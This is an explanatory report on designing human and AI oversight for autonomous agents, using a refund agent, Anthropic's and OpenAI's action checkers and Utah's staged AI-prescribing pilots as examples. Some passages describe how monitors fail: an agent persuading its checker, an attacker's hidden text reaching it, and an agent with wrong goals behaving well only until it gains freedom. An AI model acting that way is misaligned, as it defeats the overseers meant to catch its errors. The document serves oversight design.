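IMDA advises deployers to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean that reviewers approve actions without thinking. It also suggests tracking response times, since very quick decisions may indicate fatigue or automation bias, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from those of other reviewers.

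An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent is wrong:

override rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Here *p* is the share of the agent's actions that are wrong, *d* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of correct actions that they wrongly reject. If employees catch 60% of errors and reject 2% of correct refunds, they override 4.9% of refunds when the agent is wrong 5% of the time, but 2.6% when it is wrong 1% of the time. The override rate nearly halves even though the employees review just as well as before. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by planting errors, because they then know how many there are to catch.

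Some evidence suggests that response times can help show whether reviewers are catching defects. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although part of the extra time probably went on the repair. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably predict misses. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers take longer over more complex cases, which is more informative than a single average.

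They also warn that these measurements are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change how they work to improve their numbers. An employee whose bonus depends on a high override rate has a reason to reject good refunds. The retailer should use the figures to adjust workloads and training, and investigate a sudden change before blaming anyone.

### AI-assisted review and fixed limits

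In Anthropic's experiment, the AI check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. People caught six that it missed, so using both would have raised detection to only 89.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the AI check. Users chose between the two, so differences in the users or their work could explain some of the gap.

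Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version in which the checker received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it had read. This made it harder for the agent to persuade the checker to make a bad decision, or for an attacker's hidden text to reach it. A fast filter first looked at each risky action, and a slower check with step-by-step reasoning reviewed whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 such actions in the test, the true share could be as high as about 28%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

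*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's coding agent, in which a second agent decides whether to allow actions that would cross the boundary of a restricted environment. With this system, the coding agent stops for human approval about 200 times less often.

An AI reviewer can also work alongside people by passing them doubtful cases. Suppose 1% of the retailer's 5,000 small daily refunds are wrong, and an AI reviewer has the same error rates as Anthropic's full system. It would flag about 42 wrong refunds and 20 correct ones. Employees would examine these 62 cases carefully and have good reason to stay alert, since about two-thirds would be real errors. Eight or nine wrong refunds would still go through each day. The retailer can't assume that error rates measured on coding commands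 apply to refunds, so it should test the AI reviewer with planted errors too. The reviewer should preferably use a different model from the agent, since two copies of one model may misread the same claim. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Fixed limits need no one's attention while the agent works. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company confines its coding agent to a restricted environment. The agent can contact expected internet addresses without approval, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and can never contact certain others.

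The retailer can use such a limit if its employees fail their test. Suppose they catch 60% of planted errors instead of the required 86%. If the agent's error rate is at its upper bound of 2.4%, about three wrong refunds of $100 to $200 would get through each day, but the retailer accepts only one. Software could restrict the agent to about 100 refunds of this size a day, which would reduce the wrong ones that get through to about one, and employees would decide the other 200 themselves.

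## Widening autonomy in stages and testing again after changes

Before release, testers can only try the complaints they have collected or thought of. A cautious deployer therefore starts with more oversight than the test results seem to require, and relaxes it as evidence from real work builds up. The deployer can do this one action at a time, for example by letting the refund agent give store credit without approval while still requiring approval for card payments.

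At first, the agent reads each real complaint and records the refund it would make, but it has no access to the payment system. An employee decides the case without seeing the agent's proposal, and software compares the two decisions. If they differ, a senior employee works out which was right, because the first employee may have made the mistake. This stage puts no money at risk, but it can't show what the agent does when a payment fails, because the agent makes no payments.

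Next, the agent proposes each refund and an employee approves it before payment. The retailer should count every proposal that an employee corrects as an agent error. It should also keep planting errors to test whether employees catch them. If the results remain good, the agent starts paying refunds without approval and employees check a sample afterwards.

The table gives example rules for small card refunds.

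| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | What stops or reverses progress |
|---|---|---|
| Runs beside employees | Four weeks and at least 3,000 cases, with the upper limit on errors inside the budget | A serious new kind of error; after the fix, the count starts again |
| Acts with approval | Four more weeks within the same limit, and employees catch enough planted errors | Misuse of a tool, or a severe error that an employee approved |
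| Acts with sampled review | None; the agent stays here while its results hold | Three errors in an evening's sample of 100, one severe error, or an untested change |

The minimum period matters because the agent would handle 3,000 small refunds in less than a day, and that day might not include a courier breakdown or a holiday rush.

The agent made 12 small errors in 3,000 tests, a rate of 0.4%. At that rate, an evening's sample of 100 would contain three or more errors, and so raise a false alarm, less than once in a hundred evenings. If the rate jumped to 4%, the first sample would raise the alarm about 77% of the time. By then the agent would have made about 200 wrong refunds, four times the daily budget, so the retailer still needs its hourly cap.

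Going back a stage also requires enough people to review the agent's decisions. If employees had to approve 5,000 refunds a day at two minutes each, the reviews would take about 167 hours of work a day. A retailer that has moved its reviewers to other jobs should decide in advance which refunds it will delay.

### Nolla Health's pilot in Utah

Utah is trying a similar sequence with an AI that prescribes acne treatments. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that the company behind it, Nolla Health, says this is the first time a US state regulator has authorised an AI to issue initial prescriptions. The pilot began in October 2026. An adult patient proves their identity, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

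The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and may not prescribe oral medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes "hard stops", rules that make the system block a case or pass it to a person. They cover severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding, and known reasons a treatment would be unsafe for the patient. These limits reduce the possible harm before any physician reviews a case.

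| Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Four weeks |
| Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case after the AI has prescribed, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | None given |

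ABC News reports these figures from the company, and the state's description matches them on the main points. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different version, with one physician at the start, daily reviews in the middle and weekly samples at the end.

To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, no missed hard stops and written approval from the state. If it misses a benchmark, it stays at its current stage. After a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event, Nolla must report the event within 24 hours and stop the AI from prescribing alone. Physicians then resume reviewing every prescription. The state can also end the agreement at any time.

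The pilot ends on 5 October 2027 unless the state extends it. Federal law may matter before then. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the AI is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all. The state office says its pilots don't interfere with the federal regulator's authority, which leaves both questions open.

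### What 100 and 500 patients can show

If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without serious harm, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 90% chance of seriously harming none of the first 100 and a 61% chance of seriously harming none of the first 500. The pilot can therefore rule out frequent serious harm, but a rare danger would probably go undetected in both stages.

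The 95% agreement rule is also fairly imprecise with so few patients. An AI that would agree with physicians on 92% of cases in the long run still has about an 18% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. An AI with a long-run rate of 96% has about a 21% chance of falling short. Nolla reports agreement above 96% in earlier real cases, but even if that figure holds in Utah, chance could delay the AI's progress.

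Agreement doesn't measure harm directly either, because a disagreement counts the same whether the physician would have preferred a slightly different cream or noticed that the patient doesn't have acne at all. In the middle stage, 95% agreement would allow 25 disputed prescriptions among 500 patients, and those patients could use the treatment for up to a week before a physician looked at their cases. That seems acceptable for most creams on the list, but it wouldn't be for a drug that can do lasting damage in a few days.

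The evidence on hard stops may be even weaker. If 5 of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the system stops all 5, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients. If 25 of 500 patients should trigger one and it stops all 25, it could still miss up to about 11%. Testers could easily improve on this by inventing 300 different patients who should all trigger a hard stop. If the system caught them all, the upper limit on its miss rate for similar patients would fall to about 1%. The state says independent firms will stress-test these rules, which is a better use of outside testers than checking more ordinary prescriptions.

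Once physicians see only a 10% sample, they may also take a while to notice a new fault. If the fault affects *n* patients, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.9^*n*

About 29 patients would have to be affected before this chance reached 95%. Physicians also review every side effect, so they should learn sooner about a treatment that burns the skin. A wrong diagnosis that looks like slow-healing acne could take much longer to find.

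### Autonomy earned by performance

Utah's approach has support from a broad group of experts. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which sets out priorities for AI safety research, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend relaxing approval requirements once an agent has demonstrated its reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They recommend that developers adjust the level of autonomy using performance data instead of fixing it once.

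Part of their reasoning is that nobody can approve every action in a long task. They cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents do more without asking but also interrupt them more often. This suggests that oversight may change form as people gain experience. They admit that regulation hasn't caught up with autonomy that grows this way. Their report doesn't cover agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals. A good record would be weak evidence that such an agent is safe, because it might behave well only until it had more freedom.

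A more ordinary objection is that a good record may consist mostly of easy cases. In Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions, Doctronic could originally leave the approval stage after 250 prescriptions in total, and most of them could have been for a few common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 for each group of medications. The retailer can do the same by counting broken items, gift cards and fraud disputes separately. For the rarest cases, it would have to add invented complaints, because waiting for real ones could take years.

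Some harms also appear too late to affect the decision to advance. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A physician who checks only whether today's renewal looks reasonable may never see that harm. The board also objected that the state hadn't consulted it. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The board now has a working group that discusses proposed pilots with the state, and Doctronic's patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

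The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects to staged pilots in general because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, but continuous review can cause approval fatigue. It makes more sense to require stronger evidence where mistakes are worse. Utah did this in another pilot, in which Legion Health's chatbot renews some psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians must approve the first 250 requests and agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the fact, and agreement must reach 99% before they review only samples. With ten disagreements in those 1,000 cases, Legion would just reach 99%, and the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 1.7%. Nolla could leave its middle stage with 25 disagreements in 500 cases, so its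 true rate could be as high as about 7%.

### Which changes need new tests

An agent's record describes the agent as it was when it did the work, so after a change the deployer has to decide which results still apply. READY, by Chatrath and colleagues, makes this easier by separating the description of the work, the rules for grading it and the requirements for release. A deployer can then reuse saved runs if only the grading rules or release requirements change.

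| What changes | What the deployer has to do |
|---|---|
| The reliability target, error budget or cost of a review | Recalculate from saved results, and check any newly chosen policy on held-out cases |
| The definition of success | Regrade the saved runs, then recalculate |
| The reviewers, their workload or their screen | Test the reviewers again |
| When people step in, if this affects what the agent does next | Run the agent again under the new policy |
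| The model, instructions, tools, permissions or memory | Run the agent again, including the attack and propensity tests |
| The customers, products or refund policy | Collect new cases and run the agent on them |

Suppose the retailer lowers its budget from 50 small errors a day to 40. Its saved test results support a limit of 46, so the retailer can tell without another test that the agent no longer qualifies to handle both store credit and small refunds alone.

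The retailer might instead decide that a refund counts as a failure if the agent never checked with the courier. Testers can regrade the old runs if the logs show each tool request. If the retailer saved only the final refund amounts, it has to rerun the tests, so complete logs are worth storing.

When an agent gains a new tool, testers should rerun even tasks that don't seem to require it. An agent given an email tool, for example, might write to the customer before checking the order and promise a refund that the policy forbids. Testers should rerun at least the cases that involve the new tool and a random sample of the others. For the retailer, a partial rerun hardly saves enough to be worthwhile, because the full set of 3,000 runs costs $1,200, the same as 600 human approvals.

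### When the model changes without notice

Many companies rent their model from a supplier over the internet. If the retailer's software always uses the supplier's latest model, the supplier can replace the model that handles refunds without anyone at the retailer knowing. The test results then apply only to the old model.

Switching to a more accurate model can increase the number of mistakes that reach customers if the confidence threshold for review stays the same. Suppose employees review every case in which the agent's stated confidence is below 90%. Out of 1,000 cases, the old model gets 74 wrong, but 60 of these are among the 300 that employees review, so 14 wrong answers reach customers unchecked. The new model gets only 40 wrong, but its stated confidence is at least 90% in 980 cases, including 38 of the wrong ones. Those 38 mistakes reach customers unchecked, nearly three times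 as many as before.

The retailer can ask for a fixed, dated version of the model, if the supplier offers one, and require notice before the supplier withdraws it. It should record which version handled each refund. It can also run the agent on the same 200 saved complaints every night, for $80, and compare its actions and confidence with those from the original tests. In the example, the share of cases above the confidence threshold jumps from 70% to 98%, which would be obvious the next morning. The nightly success rate would be a less useful warning, because 200 cases are too few to reveal a small change.

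Some agents change even when nobody updates the model. Bengio and colleagues single out agents that improve themselves through experience, and want risk assessments to account for their continuing change. A refund agent with a memory could have a milder form of this problem. The retailer could clear the memory regularly, or copy it into the test environment and repeat the tests there.

A contract can require approval for some changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla and the state to change the pilot's safety protocol only in writing, with every party's signature. Such a clause covers a model update only if the protocol identifies the model precisely enough. If the protocol just said "the AI system", an untested model could replace the original without approval.

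### Recording the decision

A deployer should write down why it chose an oversight level, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the reasoning. READY produces a "deployment profile" that covers much of this. The profile lists the oversight policy, the reliability and its confidence bound, the amount of human review, the cost, and the conditions in which the results hold.

The retailer's record for small refunds should name the version of the agent tested and give the results, the upper limit on errors, the error budget, the spending caps and the date of the next review. It should also list the failed tests, the policies that the retailer rejected, and any objections from staff. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the agent passed its first test or its tenth. The record should also name the person who made the decision and the person who can reverse it.

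Utah publishes its agreements, so outsiders can see what each company has to achieve before its AI gets more freedom. Companies send the state monthly reports, and the state says it verifies the key figures. To check whether Nolla reached 95%, an outsider would need the cases themselves, or at least the counts. Patient records are private, but the agreement lets state-approved auditors see them with identifying details removed.

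### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues, who proposed the five levels of autonomy based on the user's role, also suggest that outside bodies issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The retailer's agent might hold a level 4 certificate for refunds up to $200 in one company's order system. The certificate would no longer apply if the retailer connected the agent to its payroll system.

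A certificate could help a company that can't inspect another company's agent. If a customer's shopping agent had one, the retailer would know what had been tested and under which conditions. The retailer would still have to confirm that the agent it was dealing with was the certified one.

Utah's agreements are probably the closest thing to a certificate now in use. Each covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks for up to 12 months, and the state can extend it twice. Companies may suggest safety benchmarks, but the state must approve them. The state says an agreement isn't an endorsement, whereas a certificate would be meant for others to rely on.

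A certificate should expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the model, tools, permissions or users change, or if the agent causes serious harm. Recertifying after every change could be impractical for an agent that its developers update every week. The certifier could approve minor changes in advance, such as new wording in a refund policy, provided the developer repeats an agreed set of tests and submits the results. A new model should still require a new certificate.

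Independence is harder to arrange. A certifier that developers choose and pay has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one will lose customers. A government office avoids that problem but may have others. Utah's office, for example, must by law foster innovation as well as protect the public. Nolla's chief medical adviser also belongs to the physician team overseeing its pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, so the company may have some influence over the agreement rate that decides whether it advances.

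A regulator could assign certifiers to developers and pay them from fees charged to all developers. Certifiers could publish refusals as well as approvals, so that a developer couldn't quietly try one certifier after another until it passed. Certifiers would still depend on the developer for access to the model and its records, including the records of past misbehaviour that METR wants assessors to examine. A certifier that doesn't get this access should refuse the certificate.
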